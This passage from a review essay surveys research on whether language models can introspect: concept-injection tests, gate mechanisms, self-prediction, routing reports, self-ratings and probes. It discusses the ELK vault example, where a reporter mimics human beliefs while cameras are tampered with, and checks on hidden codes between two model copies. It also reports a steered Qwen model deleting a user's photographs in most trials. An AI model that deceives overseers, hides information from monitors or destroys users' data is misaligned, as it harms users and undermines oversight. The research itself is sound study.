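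Lindsey's score requires the model both to detect an injection and to name the concept, but detection and naming may come from different processes. Injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to use the word "bread" in what it says next. A model could detect that something is odd, guess at the cause, and often guess "bread" for that reason alone.

Lederman and Mahowald found considerable support for this. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the model could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "cake" is to "bread".

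A second experiment made it look as if the model had said the concept word before the question. This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Stopping the injection at the end of the prompt sharply reduced identification. These results suggest that the model detects the disturbance first and settles on a concept later, with help from the continuing injection or from words already in the context.

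Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence on the other side. They injected a concept only during an earlier, fixed exchange and removed it before asking the model anything, so its answers could not be a response to an ongoing injection. When the model chose from a list of nine concepts, its answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one had been injected, out of a possible 3.17. It picked "programming" almost every time when that was the injected concept, but never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that traces of the earlier injection could still raise the probability of the concept without the model recognizing it. Detecting the injection is therefore a more interesting result than identifying the concept, because the concept of bread has no obvious connection with having been tampered with.

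### When a prompt has the same effect

In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has changed its activations, so a model that reports anything unusual would score as well as one that recognises interventions on its activations. Singh and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of model with "gaslight" trials, in which they injected nothing into the activations and instead told the model in the prompt "You are obsessed with X" and that everything it wants to say relates to X.

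When the only options were an injected thought or no disturbance, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on ordinary control trials. But they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. By itself this isn't clearly a mistake, since an instruction to be obsessed with something arguably puts a thought into a model, and neither option described that situation well.

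Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed close to chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been changed. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These failures are more informative because the models could have identified the gaslight trials just by reading the instruction in the prompt.

Singh and colleagues show that success with two options doesn't establish that a model is monitoring its activations, because a general sensitivity to irregularity would produce the same answers. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They also accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where those states came from.

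### What happens inside the model

Studies of the mechanism can test some of these explanations more directly. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Gemma3-27B that produce a "yes" in response to an injection. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on his results.

They first tested whether some concept vectors simply point in a "yes" direction. If a single direction decided the answer, reversing a vector that triggered detection should stop it from doing so. For pairs of concepts that the model detected well, they injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

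They then used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate the computation of one layer with a few active items at a time. Two kinds of item stood out. "Gate" items push the model towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted. "Evidence carriers" respond more strongly to larger changes in particular directions, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect.

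To test whether the gates matter, the researchers reset them to their normal values during injected runs, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the quieter values into runs without an injection produced false reports of detection in up to 25.1% of trials. Changing the items that most directly promote "yes" had almost no effect. The model seems to say "yes" because an injection removes what normally makes it say "no".

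This mechanism comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, could first tell whether there was an injection after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. So a low detection rate may partly reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself.

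*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a push towards "yes" would not help the model answer correctly. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or nowhere, and the model must answer with the label of the affected word or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own earlier output as a clue. A model that guessed among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

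| Model | Right position when there was an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and some ways worked badly. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection. The researchers also kept only the concepts that the models located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would be lower for concepts in general.

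Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. One group affects whether the model reports a position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. The researchers gave the first group its outputs from an injection at one word and the later heads their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the word from the later heads' injection in about 38% to 40% of trials and the other word in 3% to 5%.

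Random vectors of the same size did not produce correct answers, so the models were not just responding to the size of a change. Putting the concept word in the text had little effect. This second result partly addresses the concern raised by the gaslight trials, although adding one odd word is a much milder manipulation than instructing a model to be obsessed.

The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and does more than put it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state. The evidence carriers and gates are more sophisticated than the unit in the first section that fires when p exceeds 2, because they respond to some directions more than others. But a large collection of such detectors could still switch off a default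 "no" without any part of the model representing that a thought is present. The mechanism is evidence against a simple push toward "yes", but it does little to settle whether the report is second-order.

### Injected pain that models do not report

The models in these studies detected at least some of what researchers injected, but Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found no such ability in eight open models. When asked whether anything in their computation had changed, the models gave answers that distinguished real interventions from sham ones no better than chance.

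In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) then tried a state with more obvious consequences. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this direction to three models from the Llama and Qwen families while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing.

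The injection can change what a model writes during the task, so the model might work out the answer from its own words. Ferrara therefore repeated each question with the same text and no injection. For the two smaller models, reports with the injection were almost never right when the text-only reports were wrong. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials with an injection. Keeping the direction active during the question and the answer made little difference. At about the strength used in the original work, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

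Planting states is most useful with a null result like this one, because Ferrara could show that there was something to report. A linear probe at the point where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After some extra training, the smaller models reported the pain state correctly on every new task. The state also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under the sadness direction.

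The label "pain" may be wrong, however. When Ferrara had the models complete the phrase "I feel", the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", and none of the 160 completions included a word for physical pain. If the state is closer to shame, a model could be right not to call it pain. But this would not explain why the models so often answered that nothing had changed.

Prompting may partly explain why Ferrara's result was null when others were positive. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, the average probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect one, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. In a larger Llama model, the same document made accuracy worse. Ferrara tried three wordings in the main experiment and several other ways of asking, so the null result doesn't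 depend on a single prompt, but an untested prompt might still produce a different result.

### From planted states to unplanted ones

Detecting a planted state shows that an instrument can detect that kind of state, at that strength and under that prompt. Applying the result to an unplanted state means assuming that the two states are alike in whatever ways the instrument responds to.

Researchers can test part of this assumption by calibrating on some planted states and testing on others. The results have been mixed. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma, raised its detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Ferrara trained models to report some emotions and topics, then injected others. The models often reported nothing or gave the new state the label of a similar one from training. If an instrument calibrated on some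 planted states fails on others, there is little reason to trust it on states that nobody planted.

A researcher could check the strength of an injection in a similar way, by measuring how active the direction for "bread" is when a model reads about bread and then injecting it at that strength. If the model reports only injections several times stronger, its failure to report an ordinary state is not evidence that the state is absent.

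The test conditions also make detection easier than it would be in normal use. Lindsey warns the model about injections in the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to notice the injected concept in 2 of 50 answers. Planted tests also contain an injection in about half the trials, whereas real disturbances might be rare. Suppose one conversation in a hundred contains a disturbance and the model reports 20% of them. Zero false alarms in 100 control trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce 20 correct reports and about 297 false ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 10 false reports, and most reports would be right. Telling these two cases apart takes thousands of control trials.

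For self-reports, a more basic difference is that an injection makes a concept active and also makes the model's state inconsistent with the text it has just read. Studies of mechanism suggest that detection depends largely on this inconsistency. When a model forms a plan or a belief in its ordinary work, the state fits the text, so there is no inconsistency to detect. In Gemma, the gates that favour "no" are most active under these conditions. Success at reporting injected concepts is therefore evidence that a model can sometimes notice interference, but it gives little reason to expect accurate reports about states that the model built for itself.

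## Whether a model represents its own unplanted states

Most of a network's states arise without an experimenter planting them. A network can track a game board or follow a plan without any part of it representing that it does so. People can therefore agree that a network tracks the board or follows the plan and still disagree about whether it represents itself as doing so.

### What a report has to depend on

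Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that a report depends on internal states in a way the input alone would not allow. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of those states, like the descriptions a reflective program obtains of its own values.

The "input alone" condition makes sense only relative to an observer with limited means, because a language model computes its activations from its input and anyone with a copy of the weights could repeat the calculation. Usable information is based on the same idea. Song and colleagues, whose 2025 proposal Singh and colleagues discuss, set the limit by the amount of computation. On their account, a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same amount or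 less.

The importance of the second condition depends on what one means by introspection. Some philosophers think of it as an inner sense, or as a thought about one's own mental states. Others think people know their own minds through the same inferences they use to understand everyone else, or by looking at the world. For example, I can find out whether I believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining. A language model could meet these weaker standards fairly easily. Singh and colleagues criticize the stronger claim that models can inspect their own activations.

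Accurate reports can't establish the stronger claim, as the unit that fires when p is above 2 showed. Singh and colleagues compare such a detector to a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms. Calling the bend a representation of temperature adds little unless something uses it as a stand-in for temperature. They suggest looking for further evidence:

- The state generalises as its supposed content would. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
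- Other parts of the network use the state as information about processing, for example to hedge an uncertain answer.
- Experiments can separate the content from the cue. If large activations trigger a report of tampering, researchers can try large activations without tampering, and tampering without large activations.

They regard all of this as provisional evidence, since philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

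### Labels made from a model's own activations

In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues turned a model's activations into labels and asked the model to predict them. They used short first-person accounts of actions, some of which describe an ethical violation. They fitted a linear probe for violations to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then divided new accounts into two groups by the probe's score. The prompt listed accounts with their groups, and the model had to assign another account to a group. In a second version, the labels came from principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The model scored well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

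But a label that researchers compute from activations may be easy to predict from the text. Accounts of cruelty will mostly fall in one group, and a model can learn that rule from examples, as a reader could. To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe. The resulting probe still defines a direction in activation space, so a model with access to its activations could in principle predict the score. Prediction accuracy dropped close to that of always choosing the larger group. They had fitted the original probe on fewer examples than an activation has numbers, so they also ran a version with enough examples, on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, and got the same result.

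For the principal components, linear classifiers matched or beat the model when given the same number of labelled examples. The classifiers used the averaged input embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

The result with shuffled labels is weaker evidence that models lack access altogether. A model may not use a direction fitted to random labels, and it could have access to the states it uses but not to arbitrary combinations of its activations. Singh and colleagues claim only that the original success did not require privileged access, and they accept that a better version of the task might require it.

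They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. In one example, the prompt asserts that George Auriol worked in London, while the correct answer is Paris. To measure the strength of a belief, the researchers took the model's activations at each layer and each step of its answer. They inserted each one into another prompt, in place of x in "I will tell you about x", and let the model continue. The "belief dominance" of Paris is then

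BD(Paris) = (activations whose continuations mention Paris) / (layers × steps)

Singh and colleagues sorted the scores into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. They gave a linear probe only the input embeddings of two names, such as "Paris" and "London", so nothing in its input indicated a conflict. The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of examples at each level, so guessing would score 0.33.

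| Model and belief | Model's own prediction | Probe on subject and false answer | Probe on true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

When the test set kept its natural mix of levels, the probes still led by 1 to 9 percentage points. The comparison is uneven, because the probes learned from 450 labelled examples. It shows that the names contain enough information to match the model's performance, but not that a probe learns faster than the model or that the model used the names. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probe picks up how common each name is, since models tend to recall facts about common names more easily.

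### Predicting one's own behaviour

In an earlier test, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used another language model as the outside observer. They counted a fact as introspective if a model reported it correctly and a stronger model, trained on the same data about the first, did not.

The facts were about what a model would do. For example, a model asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" might answer "Togo". The researchers asked what the second character of its answer would be, so the correct reply was "o". Because the question was about a property of the answer, the model could not succeed by ignoring the hypothetical and continuing the list. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

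Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour, then tested how well they predicted their behaviour on new kinds of prompt. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama also predicted itself 17 percentage points better than a GPT-4o trained to predict Llama, although GPT-4o was the stronger model in general. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly. The method failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

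This is decent evidence of privileged access relative to a different model. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may succeed by simulating itself, working out "Togo" internally and then reading off the second letter. If asked what it would answer for 1, 0, 1, 1, the two-unit parity network could likewise process the string and arrive at "odd", without any part of it being about p and q. So the result doesn't establish whether second-order computation occurs.

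Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained two models to choose products for imaginary people whose preferences followed random weights on five attributes. The weights never appeared in the training data. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that best explained their choices.

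Those weights were planted, but the study also tested preferences the models already had. After training on examples of accurate self-report, the models described these preferences better, and the correlations between reported and measured weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The training may have taught the models facts about themselves, which they retrieve without monitoring any decision. An observer can also estimate the weights by watching enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

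### Training a model to report its own routing

Preferences are hard to check exactly. In Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, the models learn to report states with a definite right answer. Proprioception is the sense of where one's body is, such as the position of an arm when one's eyes are closed. The arm has a position whether or not anyone senses it, and other people can see where it is. Geiping counts a trained report as the digital equivalent if it meets three criteria:

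1. The state exists independently of the report, and an observer with full access to the model can verify it.
2. The state is internal, so nobody can read it directly from the text, though enough computation might recover it.
3. Natural changes in the state change the report, even if the visible text stays the same.

The criteria deliberately don't require a dedicated monitoring circuit. A model could meet all three without having second-order representations in Singh and colleagues' sense.

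Geiping's main example comes from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them for each token. The router does this whenever the model runs, so researchers don't have to inject a state, and they can look up which experts it chose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each layer, so a random guess at the top-ranked one would be right about 0.4% of the time.

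Geiping first trained the model to complete fixed answers to questions such as which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat", then on conversations that included the model's own replies. Each correct label came from the model's current activations, because every change to its weights could change the routing. If Geiping had stored the labels in advance, some would have described routing choices the model no longer made, and the model could have learned those labels only from cues in the text. Geiping also kept a table of the most common answer for each token, layer and type of question, and gave a tenth of the usual weight to examples that the table answered correctly.

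The table shows percentage accuracy for a smaller model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has 32 experts per layer. Geiping trained one version on routing, one on the final predictions and one on predictions read from intermediate layers.

| What the model had to report | Random guess | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked expert | 3.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
| Expert at a given rank | 3.1 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
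| Leading expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Likeliest next token other than the actual one | under 0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 |
| Layer at which the prediction settled | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

A model trained only to name the top-ranked expert was right 70.5% of the time overall and 62.5% of the time on questions where the lookup table was wrong, so it must have used more than the token's identity. Models with 256 experts per layer also learned the task, though Geiping describes them as only somewhat accurate.

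The lookup table is a limited baseline because it doesn't use the rest of the text. A stronger baseline would be a different language model trained on the same routing labels and given the whole conversation, similar to the comparison in Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction test.

Rounding errors allowed a more direct test of the third criterion. A model's calculations differ very slightly depending on whether it processes a conversation alone or in a batch with others, so if two experts are nearly tied, the same text can activate different ones. On these near-ties, the trained model usually named one of the two leading experts. But when the choice differed between the two ways of running it, its reports were no better than chance at identifying which one was active, so they did not track a change in state when the text stayed the same.

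The difference may be too small for the model to detect. Or the model may estimate the router's choice from the activation the router received, without using the choice itself. Morris and Plunkett use the term causal bypassing for cases like this, where a report is accurate but does not depend on the state it describes. Geiping also overrode the router in some trials. The reports were mostly better than chance, but not when a random expert replaced the top-ranked one. This fits causal bypassing, because the router's input contains no information about a random replacement.

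The routing was unplanted, but training gave the model the ability to report it. Training also changed many of the routing choices, so the states that the model learned to report differed somewhat from the ones it started with. The ability did not extend far beyond routing. After training on the routing questions, the model detected 1.2% of injected concepts, compared with none before, and its accuracy at predicting its own behaviour went from 41.3% to 39.6%. There is little sign that it used information about its routing except to answer questions about it.

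### What numeric self-ratings measure

Developers also ask models to rate their own states without training them to do so accurately. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They built each probe from the difference in a model's activations under two contrasting instructions, such as to act happy and to act sad. They then ran eight models through 100 conversations of ten turns each. After every turn, they asked for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer from the conversation before continuing.

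The association between the probe score and the rating depended on when the probe was read. The table gives the average association over the eight models, in standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of the probe score.

| Where the researchers read the probe | Association with the rating, across the four states |
|---|---|
| Over the model's last reply, before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
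| At the start of its answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of its next reply, with no rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |

Asking the model for a rating moved the probe score by about 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking how long the last reply had been. Over a conversation, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the pre-question probe scores fell. So the rating is weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

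Steering showed that the ratings depend on something internal. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average effect was between 0.9 and 2.1 points. In the two smallest Llama models, they also tried 20 random directions, and half of the probe directions had a larger effect than any of the random ones.

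Yet the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. A finer comparison favoured the correct pairing over shuffled ones, so the count slightly understates the match. In Llama 8B, however, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user, almost as much as with their ratings of "the assistant". Ratings matched the right probe no better in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

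These ratings therefore depend on internal states without reliably describing the state in the question. But this may be partly due to the probes, which come from instructions to act in a certain way and may capture the tone of a reply more than any underlying state. Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes by steering the models' replies, and a separate model usually recognised the intended change. They also warn that a probe at the start of the answer may partly read the number the model is about to give.

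### Concepts that are ready to be put into words

Global workspace theories of the mind hold that many specialised processes can use information once it enters a shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) proposed that transformers have something similar. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the proposal and extends it to Mamba models, which have a running state as well as a residual stream.

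The instrument is called the Jacobian lens. For an activation h at some layer, it calculates

r = Jh, where J is the average of ∂z/∂h

Here z is the sum of the final layer's activations at the current and later positions, and J estimates how a small change in h usually affects z. The model's output stage then converts r into a ranking of words. The lens is not trained on labelled concepts, so it avoids the problem of a probe learning the answer from its labels.

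Some results concern states that nobody edited. One prompt is about what lies across the northern border of the U.S. state that contains the Space Needle. The model is expected to represent "Seattle" as an intermediate step, though the prompt never mentions it. At one layer of Mamba-2, the lens ranked "Seattle" first in the running state from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell outside the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned. A question about the month whose birthstone is emerald gave the opposite pattern. "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the top 100 in the running state.

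Those examples were selected, but Wang and Reid also ran broader tests. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, the lens scored 0.475 on Mamba-2's residual stream, 0.557 on its running state and 0.679 on both together. A score of 1 would mean that the lens always ranked the concept first. Scrambling the running state's coordinates reduced the combined score to 0.431. Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words. Late in the list, the lens found about seven of the earlier words in the running states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

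In one experiment, Wang and Reid injected a concept into a model's running state and asked the model to name it. Nemotron, which combines Mamba layers with attention, named 93 of 99 concepts, while Mamba-1 named none. The prompt included the start of the answer, which already affirmed that there was something to report. Wang and Reid say the experiment does not test whether a model can reliably report its unedited states.

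The unedited results are good evidence that a model represents concepts in a form it could soon put into words, but a concept such as Seattle is about the world. If asked what it was thinking about, the model could output "Seattle" just because it represents the city, without representing the fact that it was considering Seattle.

One of the measurements made without edits comes closer to testing self-control. Wang and Reid quote their earlier result for Qwen3.6-27B, in which the lens's top five words included a concept 38% of the time when the model was told to focus on it and 7% of the time in the control condition. The instruction to focus did not increase this rate in the running states of the three Mamba models they tested. Ji-An and colleagues make a related claim, that models can control their activations on request. Singh and colleagues argue that a model would get the same result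 by controlling the content it generates, which models are already known to do.

### An agent that allows for its own actions

In a much smaller network, it is easier to ask whether using one's own state requires a readable record of it. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trained a recurrent network with 192 units to predict a signal with four channels. The network sometimes acted, and each action a changed one channel:

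new value = old value + 2a

To predict that channel well, the network had to account for its own effect on it, which Ye reports it could do fully. Ye then looked for a record of recent action in the network. An extra training target pushed the network to distinguish between acting now, having acted within the last 50 steps, and having been inactive for longer, but a linear probe identified only 12.3% of the moments when the network had recently acted. A simpler probe for whether it was acting now reached 70%, which Ye attributes to the action's visible effect on the current input.

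Ye concludes that a system can use its own actions in prediction without representing that it has acted. This is plausible, but the 12.3% is hard to interpret alone. It doesn't include how often the probe wrongly reported recent action, and a probe can score low on one category because the others are more common. Ye's nonlinear probe scored 1.4% because it collapsed into giving the most common answer, while a readout based on slow averages reached 34%. So some record of recent action was probably available. A weak record is unsurprising, because an action's effect on the signal ended when the action did, and remembering it would not help much with prediction.

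Adding one input raised the probe's score to 56.5%. This input was a fading trace of the network's actions:

trace now = 0.95 × previous trace + 0.05 × size of the current action

After 50 steps without action, about 8% of the trace remains, so the input already contains much of the information the probe was meant to detect. Ye compares the trace to proprioception, but the designer also planted the answer in the system by including it. In a separate experiment, the trace made almost no difference to how useful the actions were for prediction. Knowing the current action reduced the prediction error by 80.7% with the trace and 81.1% without it.

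Ye's more positive result concerns whether a network is currently acting. After training made this state readable, Ye removed the target. The probe's accuracy stayed at 94.9% in a network whose actions came from its own state, but fell to 53.9% in a control network whose "actions" were random noise with similar statistics. Ye takes this to mean that networks keep a self-representation only while it helps with prediction. But the weights were frozen during this test, so the control network can't have lost the representation through further learning. A change in its inputs or activity might explain the fall instead. Most of these experiments also used a single random starting point.

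### What an outside reading adds

Researchers can read a model's state from outside without asking it a question. This matters most for Martorell and Bianchi's ratings, where the question itself displaced the state. A probe on the previous reply can at least measure something before that happens, even if the probe's label is uncertain. Researchers can also check a router's choice exactly in the near-ties where Geiping's model could only guess.

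Probes can also help show whether a model lacks a state or has it but doesn't report it. Ferrara's probes distinguished the injected pain state from sadness almost perfectly, while the models reported nothing. For unplanted states, researchers can compare the model's report and a probe on its activations with a classifier that is given only the input. If the probe is more accurate than the input-only classifier and the report isn't, the model probably has information that it fails to report. In the belief-dominance study, the input-only classifier did as well as the model, so the model's answers were not evidence that it had used information about its own state.

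A probe alone can't show that one state represents another. A record of the parity network's state would vary with p and q, but so would any unit that helps compute the answer. A better test would change the supposed record while leaving p and q unchanged. If the network still gave the right parity but misreported its own state, that would be evidence of a separate record that the report uses. If the parity answers changed too, the supposed record would be part of the ordinary calculation.

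## What shows that a reading tells us more than we knew

A probe can correctly read a state that training built and the network uses, and the people who built the probe may still learn nothing new. Suppose a probe separates French from English in a language model's activations. Almost everyone would have predicted this, because a model that writes good French must treat the two languages differently. Anyone can also see which language a text is in without a probe.

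Wentworth argues in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, a 2022 LessWrong post, that an experiment gives people no information if they already know how it will turn out. The standard measure of the information in a result is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability they gave that result beforehand. They get about 0.015 bits from a result they considered 99% likely and about 6.6 bits from one they considered 1% likely.

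Wentworth also thinks that most experiments with uncertain results measure something other than what the experimenters intended. He once worked for a company that tested different versions of its sign-up pages and took the results to show which content users cared about. The results turned out to depend mainly on how long users waited for the server, and reordering the screens had changed where in the sequence they waited. Labeling a probe "deception" when it detects a text's topic would be the same kind of mistake.

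Together, the two claims imply that experimenters can learn very little. Wentworth says only that this usually holds, and there are exceptions. People who count votes, for example, know exactly what they are measuring but not who has won. Wentworth also allows that an experiment with a known result can show whether the equipment works, and planted states can test probes in this way.

His remedy is to measure many things at once, with instruments as informative as a microscope, so that an unexpected cause might show up. One reader replied that measuring more variables also produces more chance correlations, which is the dead-salmon problem again.

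### Two reporters that do equally well in training

A reading can also repeat what people already believe, even when the model has better information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still look fine. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor must take the tampering into account in some form. The paper therefore adds a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

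People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer. A "direct translator", which converts the predictor's information into human terms, would do well on those cases, but so would a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
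|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first two rows but not the third, because the people labelling the videos would get it wrong. The two reporters therefore have the same training loss. If people do mislabel some videos, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies their mistakes.

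Checking that a reporter's answers depend on the predictor's internal state isn't enough to rule out the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center, the group behind the vault example, explains why in *ELK prize results*. A reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing what information the state contains about the situation.

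A linear probe fitted to human labels is simple and has little capacity to simulate a person. Some newer instruments are themselves language models, which have ample capacity to do so.

### Measuring the gain

A reading adds knowledge if someone who has it can predict a checkable outcome better than a baseline observer, who sees only the prompt or transcript. An outcome is checkable if researchers can establish it without the probe. For example, they can check a prediction about what is in a vault by opening it. Usable information is a measure, in bits, of how much the reading improves prediction over the baseline.

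Suppose, as an invented example, that users ask a language model 1,000 questions and include their own opinion each time. To find out whether the opinion affected the answer, researchers delete it and ask again. The answer changes for 400 of the 500 prompts where the user states the opinion forcefully and 100 of the 500 where the opinion is mild, or half of the prompts overall. A baseline observer who guesses "change" for the forceful prompts and "no change" for the mild ones will be right 800 times.

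Probe A is active exactly when the opinion is forceful. Probe B flags 100 of the forceful prompts, and the answer stays the same in 85 of these.

| Information available | Correct guesses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Prompt only | 800 |
| Probe A only | 800 |
| Prompt and probe A | 800 |
| Probe B only | 570 |
| Prompt and probe B | 870 |

Probe A only repeats what the prompt shows, so its gain is zero, even though it looks excellent by itself. With probe B, which looks nearly useless by itself, the observer changes 100 guesses, 85 from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. The net gain is 70 questions, or 7 percentage points.

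The gain depends on the baseline, as it does with usable information. An observer who ignored how forcefully users stated their opinions would be right only 500 times, and probe A would then seem to add 300 correct answers.

### An instrument that describes activations in words

Probes need labels in advance, so they can't provide an explanation that nobody has thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that doesn't need labels. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

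The instrument has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer V receives one activation, h, and writes a short text about it, z. The reconstructor R receives only the text and tries to recover the activation:

z = V(h)

ĥ = R(z)

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the loss is the total squared error over all the numbers in the activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that let the reconstructor recover the activation best.

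This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries. To make these, they showed Claude Opus 4.5 the beginning of a text and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. After this preparation, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

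The preparation matters for interpreting the results, because the verbalizer starts out imitating what a reader of the text would guess, which is close to the human simulator. The main training then rewards it for adding whatever helps to recover the activation. Much of an activation is about the input, so describing the input accurately helps too. Some descriptions quote sentences from the text word for word, but a description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it can't copy many of the texts in full.

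The researchers also tested whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

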